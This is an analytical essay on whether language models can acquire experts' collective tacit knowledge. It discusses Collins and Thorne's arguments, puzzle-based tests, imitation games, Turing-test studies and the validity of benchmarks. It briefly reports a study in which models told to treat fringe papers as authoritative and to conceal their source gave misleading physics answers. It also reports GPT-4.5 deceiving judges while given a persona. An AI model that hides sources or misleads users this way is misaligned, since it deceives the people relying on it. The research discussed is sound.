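Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living or working in the group. A cyclist who can balance perfectly still needs it to ride in traffic, because the unspoken conventions of traffic vary hugely from place to place, as Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* explains. In another of Collins's examples, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. For the lawyer with the late accounts, the equivalent might be a sense of how judges and business people in that town regard a nine-day delay. Collins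 says nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and adds that he is not making a prophecy.

### The sceptical argument

Collins and Thorne (2026) apply these ideas to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, published in April in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Their main argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Expert judgment rests on collective tacit knowledge, especially where experts have not yet reached agreement.
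2. Experts acquire this knowledge mainly through talk inside small, closed groups.
3. Language models learn from written text and take no part in the talk.
4. Language models therefore lack the knowledge on which expert judgment rests.

Their chief evidence about experts comes from a survey that Collins published in 2014. He sent a paper by a university physics professor to a small group of physicists who study gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. The paper attacked the standard way of detecting these waves. One respondent called it professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations. The physicists still recognised it as a fringe paper and chose not to study it.

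The respondents had never heard of the journal or the author, or seen similar work by him, and he had little record of scientific accomplishment. The journal and the paper seemed to draw their writers and citations from the same small circle. The style seemed off, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity, a cause that physicists considered long outdated. Collins himself gave another reason, which was that their training had taught them where to direct their attention. Two respondents acknowledged that they might be ignoring an unrecognised genius, though one thought it unlikely.

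The survey is good evidence that experts decide what to read largely by social knowledge, without working through the equations. It is weaker evidence that text cannot carry this knowledge, since an author's record, a journal's reputation and a pattern of citations all leave written traces. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria by reading. But they reply that a measure based on how often an idea appears in print would also exclude every radical new idea, whereas physicists know when to make an exception. For example, colleagues gave Joe Weber a hearing when he claimed that his detectors were vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed. This objection holds for a crude count of publications, but less clearly for a model that has also read the history of such exceptions. The survey dates from 2014, so it could not compare physicists with language models.

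### A goat after the apocalypse

For a direct comparison, Collins and Thorne altered the famous Monty Hall problem. In the original version, there is a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should accept, because A still has its original 1/3 chance of hiding the car, which leaves B with a 2/3 chance.

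In the new version, survivors of an apocalypse play the game with boxes. A goat gives them milk and meat, while a car is of little use without petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one, or take the goat visible in box C if the host allows it.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave this puzzle to 20 language models. All 20 advised the contestant to switch to B, and none considered that the prizes might have changed in value. Collins and Thorne also got replies from 14 people, after explaining the original puzzle and its solution to them. They discarded two replies that gave no reasons and two whose writers got stuck disputing the original solution. The other ten people all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car.

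The models' mistake fits Agrawal and colleagues' distinction between prediction and judgment. The models calculated the probabilities correctly but used the payoffs from the familiar version of the problem. Two of the ten people wrongly put the odds at 50:50 but noticed that the payoffs had changed.

The comparison is weaker than the scores of 20 to nil and ten out of ten suggest. One discarded reply was a bare "yes", which may have come from someone who ignored the apocalypse, as the models did. Hearing the standard solution first may have encouraged people to look for a twist. The puzzle also leaves out what the contestant wants. Even so, if the models had weighed the situation, at least one of the 20 should have mentioned the goat's new value. The result is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were retrieving a pattern.

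Collins and Thorne describe a related failure called overshadowing, in which a model overlooks a small change to a famous question and gives the famous answer. Their examples come from the writer Nikhil Anand, who tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shut in a box with a radioactive substance has an even chance of being alive. Anand changed it so that the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and the model still gave a 50% chance that it was alive. He also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal. The model had the farmer take the goat across and then go back for more, unnecessary trips, as in the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

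These mistakes are serious for anyone who relies on a model's advice, but they do little to support the argument about closed groups. People can know that dead cats stay dead without an apprenticeship in physics, and plenty of text implies it, so the model failed to apply knowledge that was available to it.

### Testing the premises

The premise that expert judgment rests on collective tacit knowledge is most plausible at the research front, where Collins has done most of his work. In medicine and law, judgment rests partly on such knowledge. The evidence on blood clots is published, and the roofer is the best source on how much he fears a bleed. But his doctor also needs a sense of how much risk other doctors would regard as defensible, and no guideline fully states that. A model without this collective knowledge could still do the rest of the judgment well.

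The laser study is the most vivid evidence that experts learn through talk, but by Collins's later account much of what the builders lacked was relational, meaning that it could have been written down but had not been. The study therefore shows that written sources were incomplete at the time, but not that they had to be. Even if people acquire collective knowledge mainly through conversation, a system that reads far more than any person might acquire some of it in another way.

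Text can carry regularities that nobody has stated. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, studied how maths tutors respond to young pupils' mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their accounts into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' way of thinking from 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake. They then gave different guides to people with no experience of tutoring maths. On a ten-point scale, the guide drawn from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts by about half a point more than the interview guide.

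The gain was mostly in how caring the replies sounded. The difference in usefulness between the two guides was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, and it rated the replies it wrote using its extracted guide above those of the expert tutors. It may have tutored better, or its scoring may have favored its own style. The extracted guide included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. The interviewed experts could easily have said this if they had thought to stress it, so in Collins's terms it was relational knowledge. The study therefore shows that a model can recover unstated practice from a written record, but not that it can recover collective tacit knowledge.

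Graded feedback may come closer to conveying tacit knowledge. When doctors mark one answer as better than another, their marks reflect standards they may be unable to describe. A baker who accepted or rejected ten thousand loaves would likewise pass on a good deal about acceptable bread without defining it. Collins and Thorne allow for this route, and agree that people could feed elements of expert talk into a model by hand. But standards change, and a model trained on last year's marks lacks the recent complaints that keep a working baker up to date.

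Developers could also supply transcripts of expert talk, or let a model listen. Collins and Thorne accept that the technology for handling speech exists or nearly exists, and even imagine placing a model among the gravitational-wave physicists. But they object that human learning has a structure: a physicist enters a specialist group after years of general training, and the group controls whom the physicist listens to. Collins spent 45 years among these physicists and acquired what he calls interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's talk without the ability to do its work. He thinks he still lacks some of their judgment because he never served an apprenticeship in physics. These difficulties are real, but they concern what a model has heard and in what order. The premise that models have no part in expert talk is true of how developers have trained them so far, but it could stop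 being true.

Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "tacit". In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Davies requires, roughly, an internal structure that represents a rule and systematically causes the behaviour that fits it. He denied that neural networks could meet this requirement, but Budding argues that some features of language models do. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts this view with Collins and Thorne's, but the two are compatible. A surgeon who retired 20 years ago may still have all the internal structures Davies requires and not know what her former colleagues now consider acceptable.

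### What models do with fringe papers

A second 2026 study, *Large language models eroding science understanding* by Collins, Grote and colleagues, tested whether models reproduce the mainstream view. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 eleven questions about gravitational waves and the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They put the same questions to two versions of the model, each supplied with ten papers on one of the topics from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox work. They told each version to treat its papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. The plain model scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the viXra versions scored between 0 and 2. The non-physicists on the team could not have told the good answers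 from the bad without help.

On these questions, the plain model's answers largely matched the experts', although it had not served an apprenticeship. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of mainstream physics online. Their explanation is reasonable, and it implies that text can carry the results of expert judgment once experts have settled a matter. Most of the questions concerned settled matters, such as whether gravitational waves exist.

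The fringe versions followed their instructions. A physicist could write similar answers if instructed to, although the study did not test this. But a physicist would know the answers were wrong, and one with a duty of independence, like the lawyer's under Rule 2.1, ought to refuse to present them as sound. Users of the fringe versions would not have had that protection.

In a harder test, described in their introduction, Collins and colleagues asked a group of models to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, an observatory for gravitational waves, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two of the models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that such a heavy system would produce a signal too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the fringe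 versions are, because nobody had told the models to ignore mainstream physics. Still, the limit on neutron stars is published, and the models were asked to write up the finding, not to check it. As with the dead cat, they seem to have missed the significance of facts available in print.

### Does only the written record improve?

Collins and Thorne also make the bolder claim that language models "seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer". On this view, people discuss a new problem, their solution enters the written record, and the next model absorbs it or a developer inserts it by hand. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass, and it still advised switching. It later answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne presume that it had picked up the discussion of Fraser's example or that someone had corrected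 it. They expect models to get the apocalypse puzzle right in the same way within a year or two of publication.

Their own paper contains a difficulty for this explanation. Collins tried another version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they do not know how. Success on the apocalypse puzzle would not settle anything now either, since both a better reasoner and a better-read one would be expected to solve it. A fairer test would give each new generation of models fresh, unpublished puzzles. If scores still rose, the written record could not be the whole explanation.

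Mathematics has since provided something close to that test. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solutions to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. The same month, OpenAI presented an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). This result implies that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, has no efficient formula of a certain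 kind.

No model could have read these proofs beforehand, because nobody had written them. The general claim that models improve only because the written record improves is therefore false. Collins and Thorne also make a more cautious claim, that only some apparent progress comes from the record, which allows for improvements in design and training. The proofs don't contradict that claim, and the glass doors may be an example of it.

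Collins and Thorne could also defend their view by classing mathematics as what they call a hypernormal field. Such fields have such complete agreement on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines should not contribute there. Mathematics fits in one respect, since mathematicians agree almost completely on what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne describe hypernormal work as limited by time and resources, not by a need for creativity, which hardly fits a problem that needed a new construction. If the label covers every field in which machines succeed, it no longer explains why they succeed.

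The proofs build on centuries of human mathematics, as Collins and Thorne could still point out, but so does the work of every human mathematician. They decline to discuss whether growing understanding in people also consists of absorbing what others have said. Without an answer, the fact that a model learned from humans cannot show that the intelligence is only in the humans, any more than a junior doctor's training shows that the intelligence is only in the doctor's teachers.

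Mathematics is nevertheless an imperfect guide to medicine and law. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI system can make thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that works. Kahneman and Klein argued that skilled intuition requires quick, reliable feedback, and proof checking provides an unusually pure form of it. A mathematical problem is also fully stated from the start, and its answer does not depend on what anyone involved wants or fears.

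Even in mathematics, a proof checker can check only part of a professional's work. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted another AI proof, on the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, which is a fault a proof checker cannot detect.

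The roofer's doctor has nothing like Lean to check any part of her decision. She can't try a thousand treatments on him and keep the best, and his outcome may never show whether she chose well.

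## Imitation games and what passing one shows

Other doctors can at least question the roofer's doctor about her advice. They might ask what would change her mind, and an impostor would probably soon slip up. Collins and his colleagues built an experiment, the imitation game, on this kind of questioning. A judge questions two hidden respondents and tries to tell the real member of a group from a pretender. The game was designed for people, but a language model can also play the pretender.

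### Talking and doing

The interactional expertise that Collins gained among the gravitational-wave physicists differs from contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a field, such as building a detector or delivering a baby. Normally, people who do the work have both. A sports coach who never played, or a journalist who has covered one science for decades, may have only the interactional kind.

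This distinction rests on what Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the separation principle. A group develops its language and practice together, so there would be no language of tennis if nobody played tennis. But they argue that an individual can come to understand the practice through the language alone. They mean that a fluent non-practitioner can make technical judgments about a practice as well as practitioners can, not that talk can teach anyone to ride a bicycle. This would matter a great deal for a system that learns from language.

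The strong interactional hypothesis, the boldest version of the claim, holds that in principle a person with only interactional expertise can become so fluent that no test by language alone could tell them from a full practitioner. Collins and Evans call it a conjecture that may be wrong, and admit that they did not really believe it when they began testing blind people to find its limits. It is also hard to test, because a pretender who fails may have had too little exposure to practitioners' talk, and one who passes may have picked up some of the practice.

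### The dispute over Madeleine

Dreyfus held that a machine would need a body and, more generally, that nobody could understand a practice without taking part in it. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered him with the case of Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not do simple tasks with her hands, yet she had become fluent by talking with the people around her. Lenat argued that if she could learn to talk about a world she had hardly handled, a computer without a human-like body could too.

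Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front, a back and a sense of both. Collins sided with Lenat on this point, but he thought computers could not be intelligent because nobody could bring them up in a society. He imagined a talking lion cub raised among people. The cub could learn what a chair is, even though a lion's legs are wrong for sitting on one, because the concept depends on the bodies of the community and not on the body of each speaker.

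Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, partly withdrew his support for Lenat. He argued that exposure to language is not enough, because cats and dogs grow up surrounded by human talk and never learn to join in. The learner also needs a suitable brain, and human brains evolved in creatures with human bodies. Madeleine had such a brain, but a computer does not start with one. Collins left open whether engineers could build an equivalent. He still rejected Dreyfus's view of practice, which implies that nobody can coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

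Madeleine's case is weak evidence for either side, since Sacks was not studying how much she understood of practices she had never tried, and Collins and Evans concede that he is not a reliable source on this. Language models also weaken the part of the argument about cats and dogs, because they are fluent without an evolved brain or a body. It is uncertain whether their fluency includes an understanding of what practitioners do, which is what an imitation game is meant to test.

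### How the game works

Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Groups and Individuals*, describe a version with three players, who communicate only in writing.

1. The judge belongs to the group under study, and writes a question that a real member should answer more convincingly than an outsider.
2. A real member answers naturally, from personal experience. The pretender, who belongs to a different group, answers as if he or she were a member.
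3. The judge compares the two unsigned answers, guesses which came from the real member, states how confident the guess is, and gives a reason.
4. The judge asks further questions, typically six to eight in all, and then gives a final verdict.

Passing an imitation game means little unless the judges can detect some pretenders. The Cardiff researchers therefore ran their games in two conditions, which *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) explains using the experiments on blindness. In the "chance" condition, a blind person pretends to be sighted and the judge is sighted. Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, so the judge should do no better than guess. In the "identify" condition, a sighted person pretends to be blind and the judge is blind. Few sighted people spend much time with blind people, so the judge should usually spot the pretender.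 As expected, blind pretenders did much better than sighted ones. Collins reports that one question they faced was how far over the line a tennis ball must land for the umpire to be sure it is out.

The first experiments in the series were on colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about red and green since infancy, and Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins as saying that judges could not distinguish them from people with normal colour vision. Judges should be able to identify people without perfect pitch, because such people rarely live among those who have it.

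A reviewer in American Scientist objected that seeing colours is a normal human capacity, and that calling it a contributory expertise stretches the term too far. The objection limits what the colour-blindness result can show about professions. A colour-blind person who has heard people talk about colour for forty years has had far more exposure to that talk than a hospital manager gets to surgeons' talk, and talk about colour is much less technical.

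### A sociologist among physicists

In 2005 Collins played the pretender himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions about the field, which both Collins and a second physicist answered. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers. Seven were unsure which came from the physicist and two chose Collins, according to *Faking it for physicists* (July 2006), a news-agency report. A blog post, *Another hoax in physics?* (July 2006), instead says that seven physicists chose Collins. His own account, in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), agrees with the news-agency report.

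The test was narrower than the headlines suggested. Collins and Evans report that the questioner could not ask for mathematics or algebra, or ask personal questions such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate. The researchers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Removing biography and style makes sense in a test of understanding, but a test of physics without mathematics leaves out much of what physicists do. Only two judges made a choice, and two judges guessing at random would both choose Collins one time in four. It is more impressive that seven could not decide, because they were specialists and still found nothing that gave him away.

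Collins repeated the test in 2015, after several years of going to about one physics meeting a year. This time eight new questions also went to astronomers and astrophysicists from the questioner's department, and to two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Average total from gravitational-wave physicists | Average total from ordinary social scientists |
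|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 19 |

The groups were tiny, but the pattern is clear. The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above the other physicists. The ordinary social scientists could hardly tell anyone apart, so everyone would have passed a game judged by laypeople.

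Collins also made a mistake because his knowledge was out of date. When asked why a future detector should be underground, he stressed that wind changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors, and he thought the physicists had answered wrongly. His answer had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that small ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins could fill such gaps with a short conversation. He found it much harder to keep track of whom to take seriously, since he no longer knew most of the people sending the emails. A language model whose training ended last year may have both problems. A search tool would help it find newer results, but would probably help less with deciding whom to take seriously.

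### Counting the guesses

Researchers summarise a set of games with the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

The denominator includes undecided judges. A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, 0 is what guessing would give on average, and a negative ratio means more judges were wrong than right. For the nine physicists in Collins's first test, the ratio was (0 − 2)/9, or about −0.22.

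Suppose 40 doctors each question a language model and a real cardiologist, and 24 correctly identify which is which. The ratio, which is correct guesses minus wrong ones divided by the total, is (24 − 16)/40 = 0.2. If all 40 had guessed at random, there would be about a 13% chance of at least 24 being right, so the result is not significant by the usual 5% standard. The developer might then announce that doctors cannot tell its model from a cardiologist.

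But the doctors may be able to tell. If they could pick out the cardiologist 60% of the time, a study with 40 judges would reach significance only about a third of the time. Researchers would need about 150 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that ability with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The developer's rule is flawed because a smaller study makes a pass more likely.

A claim that two respondents are equal needs a stricter test. Researchers should decide in advance how far from zero the ratio can be and still count as equal, then show that the plausible range of values lies inside that margin. With a margin of 0.1 on either side, this would take nearly 400 games even if the judges split evenly. The games must also be independent. Arsal and colleagues point out that some people played several roles in the original blindness study, although the analysis treated their results as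 independent.

In one version of the imitation game, judges see one answer at a time. Researchers can then separate sensitivity, the ability to tell real answers from imitations, from bias, a general tendency to say "real" or "pretender". A doctor who accepts 80% of colleagues' answers as genuine, and also 80% of the machine's, shows a bias towards saying "real" but no ability to tell the two apart.

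### Language models as pretenders

The Turing test is an imitation game in which the group being imitated is people in general. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk to one hidden partner for five minutes. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which is close to chance, so it was hard to identify. But they judged real humans to be human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 was still less convincing than real people.

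In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked to a person and a machine at once, as Turing had proposed. According to the summary in *Who are you?* (2026), they chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a persona. The model was very good at deceiving the judges, but this doesn't show that it was indistinguishable from a person. Judges who noticed no difference would have chosen it about half the time, so these judges noticed a difference and mistook it for a sign that the model was the human.

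Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to be harder to fool because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. In 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This gives a ratio of 0.03 (right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by all games). The researchers had said in advance that the model would pass if the result did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. But the 95% range calculated from their figures runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right more than twice as often as wrong.

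The average was near zero, but results varied with the reasons judges gave. Many took slang or a missing comma as a sign of a human, and the ratio was −0.35 when they relied on language in this way. It was 0.14 when they looked for a personal self, for instance through memories or tastes, and 0.29 when they relied on the known habits and weaknesses of language models, although that last effect fell just short of significance. Style also mattered in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), where statistical models could predict judges' choices between humans and GPT-4 or GPT-5 from linguistic features of the answers. General familiarity with AI seems to help judges little. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a test with 284 participants in which knowledge of language models had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

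Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that none of the earlier studies followed Turing's instructions. Turing set no time limit, and he asked whether judges would be wrong as often as when a man pretends to be a woman, not whether they would do better than chance. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 trials of each game without a time limit, and only one judge mistook the model, GPT-4-Turbo, for the human. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature.

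GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, so this result is poor evidence about current models. GPT-4 had done much better in five-minute chats, which suggests that the test's design matters, although the instructions to the model and the judges differed too. More time does not always help judges identify the machine. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a replication of the three-player test with 15-minute games, in which judges correctly identified GPT-5 with a persona only 41% of the time.

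Text-only tests miss other weaknesses. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, listeners judged the best system's English speech to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers. Segersven and Henttonen mention an imitation game among rock climbers, which is perhaps the closest precedent for a professional test. The model knew the slang and the facts, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

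### A game for doctors and lawyers

Most humans cannot practise medicine, so passing for a human is a poor test of a doctor. The judges in a medical imitation game should be people who do the work being tested. For the man with the clot, they would be specialists who regularly decide whether to continue anticoagulants. Each judge would question a real specialist and a language model. In some games, a doctor from another field would replace the model, and the judges ought to be able to tell that doctor from the specialist. In others, both respondents would be real specialists, so the judges could only guess. The judges should not know which kind of game they are playing.

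They should write their own questions and be free to follow up. One might ask what the doctor would do if the roofer admitted skipping his tablets on working days. A lawyer judging the buyout case might ask how to respond if the client's mother rang the office to ask what was going on. Both questions are technically simple, but a good answer depends on knowing what can go wrong and what the professional owes to each person involved.

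Some of the restrictions from the physics test should stay, because a question about the respondent's medical school, for example, would expose the machine without testing its judgment. An editor should rewrite all the answers in the same plain style, and a second specialist should check that the editing has not removed any meaning, because a doctor's hesitation may be part of the advice. Calculations should be allowed, since doctors and lawyers work with risks and sums of money.

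Evans and colleagues point out that pretending is easier when real members of the target group give varied answers, because more replies then seem plausible. If ten partners in a law firm would give ten different assessments, as Furlong suggests, a machine could pass with another that matches none of them. In games about gender, pretenders did worse when small teams wrote the questions and the genuine answers. Teams of lawyers might make the test harder in the same way, but they might also leave out an unusual answer that a good lawyer would give alone.

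A machine can also fail an imitation game because its answer is better than a person's. If the answer covers more of the research than any doctor could remember, the judge will recognize it as the machine's, even though the patient may be better off with it. Judges should therefore say separately which answer they would rather act on. Doctors have already been unable to tell an AI system's diagnoses from their colleagues'. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed judging machine-written legal work by whether it persuades.

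Suppose a model passed several hundred such games, with judges who reliably caught doctors from other fields. Prepared answers would be very unlikely to explain this, because the judges would have chosen questions that nobody could foresee. The result would also be evidence against Collins and Thorne's conclusion that models lack the collective knowledge behind expert judgment, at least for the part of that knowledge that shows in conversation.

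For work done in words, passing an imitation game would come close to showing contributory expertise as well. A lawyer who can talk a client through the buyout is already doing much of the job, whereas a surgeon who can only talk about surgery cannot operate. Collins admits to a similar difficulty about coaches and project managers, who contribute to a practice by talking. He leaves unresolved whether that counts as practising.

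The game rewards resemblance to professionals, so a pass would not show that the model's judgment is good. If specialists tend to keep patients on anticoagulants for too long, the best imitator will do so too. The physician who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands could presumably have discussed medicine as well as his colleagues. The game also starts after someone has put the case into words. A judge who asks about the roofer's job has already noticed that it matters, so the model does not have to. A model that explains convincingly when a lawyer should refuse to act may also still go ahead when a client presses it.

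Collins and Evans do not require a person to pass an imitation game to count as having interactional expertise. They accept that the game may set "an impossibly high standard" for many researchers who know a field well, and most of their results compare groups, so the results cannot certify an individual. Yet Collins later wrote that a person can be said to understand a practice if they can pass. The two positions are consistent if passing is strong evidence of understanding and failing is only weak evidence against it.

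That is reasonable for people, because the only known way for a person to answer specialists' questions so well is to spend years among them. A language model becomes fluent in a different way, which may include being rewarded for answers that people merely found convincing. If a model passes, evidence is therefore also needed about the decisions it makes when nobody has asked it to sound like a doctor.

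## From a test score to a claim about judgment

An evaluator who concludes from a high exam or benchmark score that a model has good judgment is assuming that the test measures judgment. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. An exam on anticoagulants might mostly measure memory for guidelines or familiarity with how examiners phrase questions, and the evaluator couldn't tell this from the score.

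### From the answer sheet to the clinic

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, argued from the early 1990s that a test is never valid in itself. Each conclusion people draw from its scores depends on a chain of inferences, and each inference needs its own evidence. The chain runs from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to real practice, and from practice to a decision to trust. Suppose a language model scores 90% on 200 vignettes about anticoagulants, and a hospital is considering whether to let it advise patients like the roofer.

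The score has to reflect how good the answers were. That requires a sound answer key and graders who apply it fairly. A case like the roofer's may have no sound key, because good specialists would disagree about it. Graders can also give credit for things that have little to do with quality, as when a rubric rewards long lists.

The hospital then has to infer that the model would do about as well on another 200 vignettes of the same kind. Exam boards protect this inference by keeping their questions secret. With a language model, the inference can fail if the training data included test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. It can also fail if the model's answers change with the wording of the question, or if the developer has updated the model since the test.

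Good performance on vignettes may not carry over to patients. A vignette about a roofer already mentions his job, whereas a real roofer may not bring it up. Exam boards rely on other evidence to cover this gap. A candidate for a medical licence has usually spent years working on hospital wards under senior doctors, so the exam is one check among many. For a language model, there may be little evidence besides the exam score.

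Even if a model would do well in practice, whether it should be trusted with a particular job depends on how much harm its mistakes would do, who would catch them, and what care patients would get without it. Mistakes by a widely used model are also correlated, because the same blind spot can harm similar patients in every hospital that uses it, rather than just some of one doctor's patients.

Better evidence for one step does not support the others. If the hospital commissioned 200 new vignettes and kept them secret, it would have much less reason to worry about contamination, but just as much reason to worry about what patients leave out.

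### Strange intelligence

Exam boards also rely on facts about people that are so obvious nobody writes them down. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that these facts may not hold for machines. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and "strange" when it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we do not expect. A strange intelligence may surpass every human at one task and fail at another that seems easier.

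Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody should infer from this that they can cope with everything a person with the same score can. In people, solving visual and verbal puzzles may correlate with wider abilities, but a different kind of system could solve the puzzles without having those wider abilities.

Professional exams have the same problem, and the way examiners choose questions makes it worse. A question that every candidate gets right does not help rank candidates, so examiners tend to drop it. No medical exam includes a question about whether a dead patient needs a painkiller. Yet GPT-4o said that a cat that was already dead had an even chance of being alive, so an exam that tests human doctors well may leave out the questions that would reveal a machine's worst weaknesses.

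Chilson and Schwitzgebel are just as critical of sceptics who treat one absurd mistake as proof that a system has no real ability. They discuss image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make these programs mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics concluded that the programs had only a superficial grasp of what they labelled, but Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the data that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people also fall for optical illusions, and that nobody takes this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

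That seems right about ability, but it is less reassuring about trust. Hospitals design their checks to catch human mistakes, for example by having a second nurse confirm a dose. They have few checks for mistakes that no human would make, so a strange error may be more likely to reach the patient than an equally serious familiar one. Evaluators might also excuse every failure as strangeness, which would make the claim of ability impossible to test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mostly avoid this by tying intelligence to particular goals in particular environments. An evaluator who follows them has to say which decisions the model is supposed to be good at.

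### One case barely predicts the next

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported on experienced doctors who worked through simulated cases, some with actors playing the patients. Colleagues had identified some of the doctors as outstanding diagnosticians. The researchers hoped to find the general skill that set these doctors apart, but nearly all the doctors worked the same way, forming a few hypotheses early and then testing them. A doctor's problem-solving score on one case barely predicted the score on the next.

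Later researchers took this to mean that diagnostic skill depends heavily on knowledge of the condition at hand. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) summarise the current theory of expertise similarly in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*. On this theory, experts have organised what they know about their field so that the right part comes to mind when they need it, but they have no superior general problem-solving skill.

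Low correlations between cases have a consequence that testers can calculate. If scores on any two cases correlate at r, then the reliability of a test of n cases, meaning the correlation to expect between scores on two such tests, is

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Reviews of this research usually put r between 0.1 and 0.3. If r is 0.2, a test of five cases has a reliability of 0.56, and it takes 16 cases to reach 0.8. This is one reason medical schools moved from exams with one or two long cases to exams with many short ones.

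A language model's success or failure on a single case, even a baffling one, is therefore poor evidence about whether it has judgment. Because r could be higher or lower for language models than for doctors, evaluators would have to measure it for models. Elstein's finding also makes it doubtful that doctors have a general quality of judgment that a machine might lack. A claim about a model should therefore concern a narrower ability, such as deciding whether to continue anticoagulants.

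### When the experts disagree

However many cases a test contains, someone has to mark the answers, and experts often disagree on questions of judgment. Medical educators address this with the script concordance test. The candidate reads a vignette and a hypothesis, then rates how a piece of new information affects the hypothesis on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. In an example from Lubarsky and colleagues, a doctor suspects a stroke in a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side, then learns that she uses an oestrogen cream once a day.

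Nobody writes an answer key. A panel of experts takes the test, and candidates earn credit according to how many panellists gave the same answer. This is concordance scoring, and *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* gives the rule:

credit = panellists who chose this answer / panellists who chose the most popular answer

Suppose the hypothesis for the man of 61 with chest pain is a torn aorta, and the new information is that his brother died suddenly at 40. Of ten panellists, six say this makes a tear more likely, three say much more likely, and one says the likelihood is unchanged. A candidate who answers "more likely" earns 6/6, or 1 point. "Much more likely" earns 3/6, or 0.5, and "unchanged" earns 1/6, or 0.17. The other two answers earn nothing.

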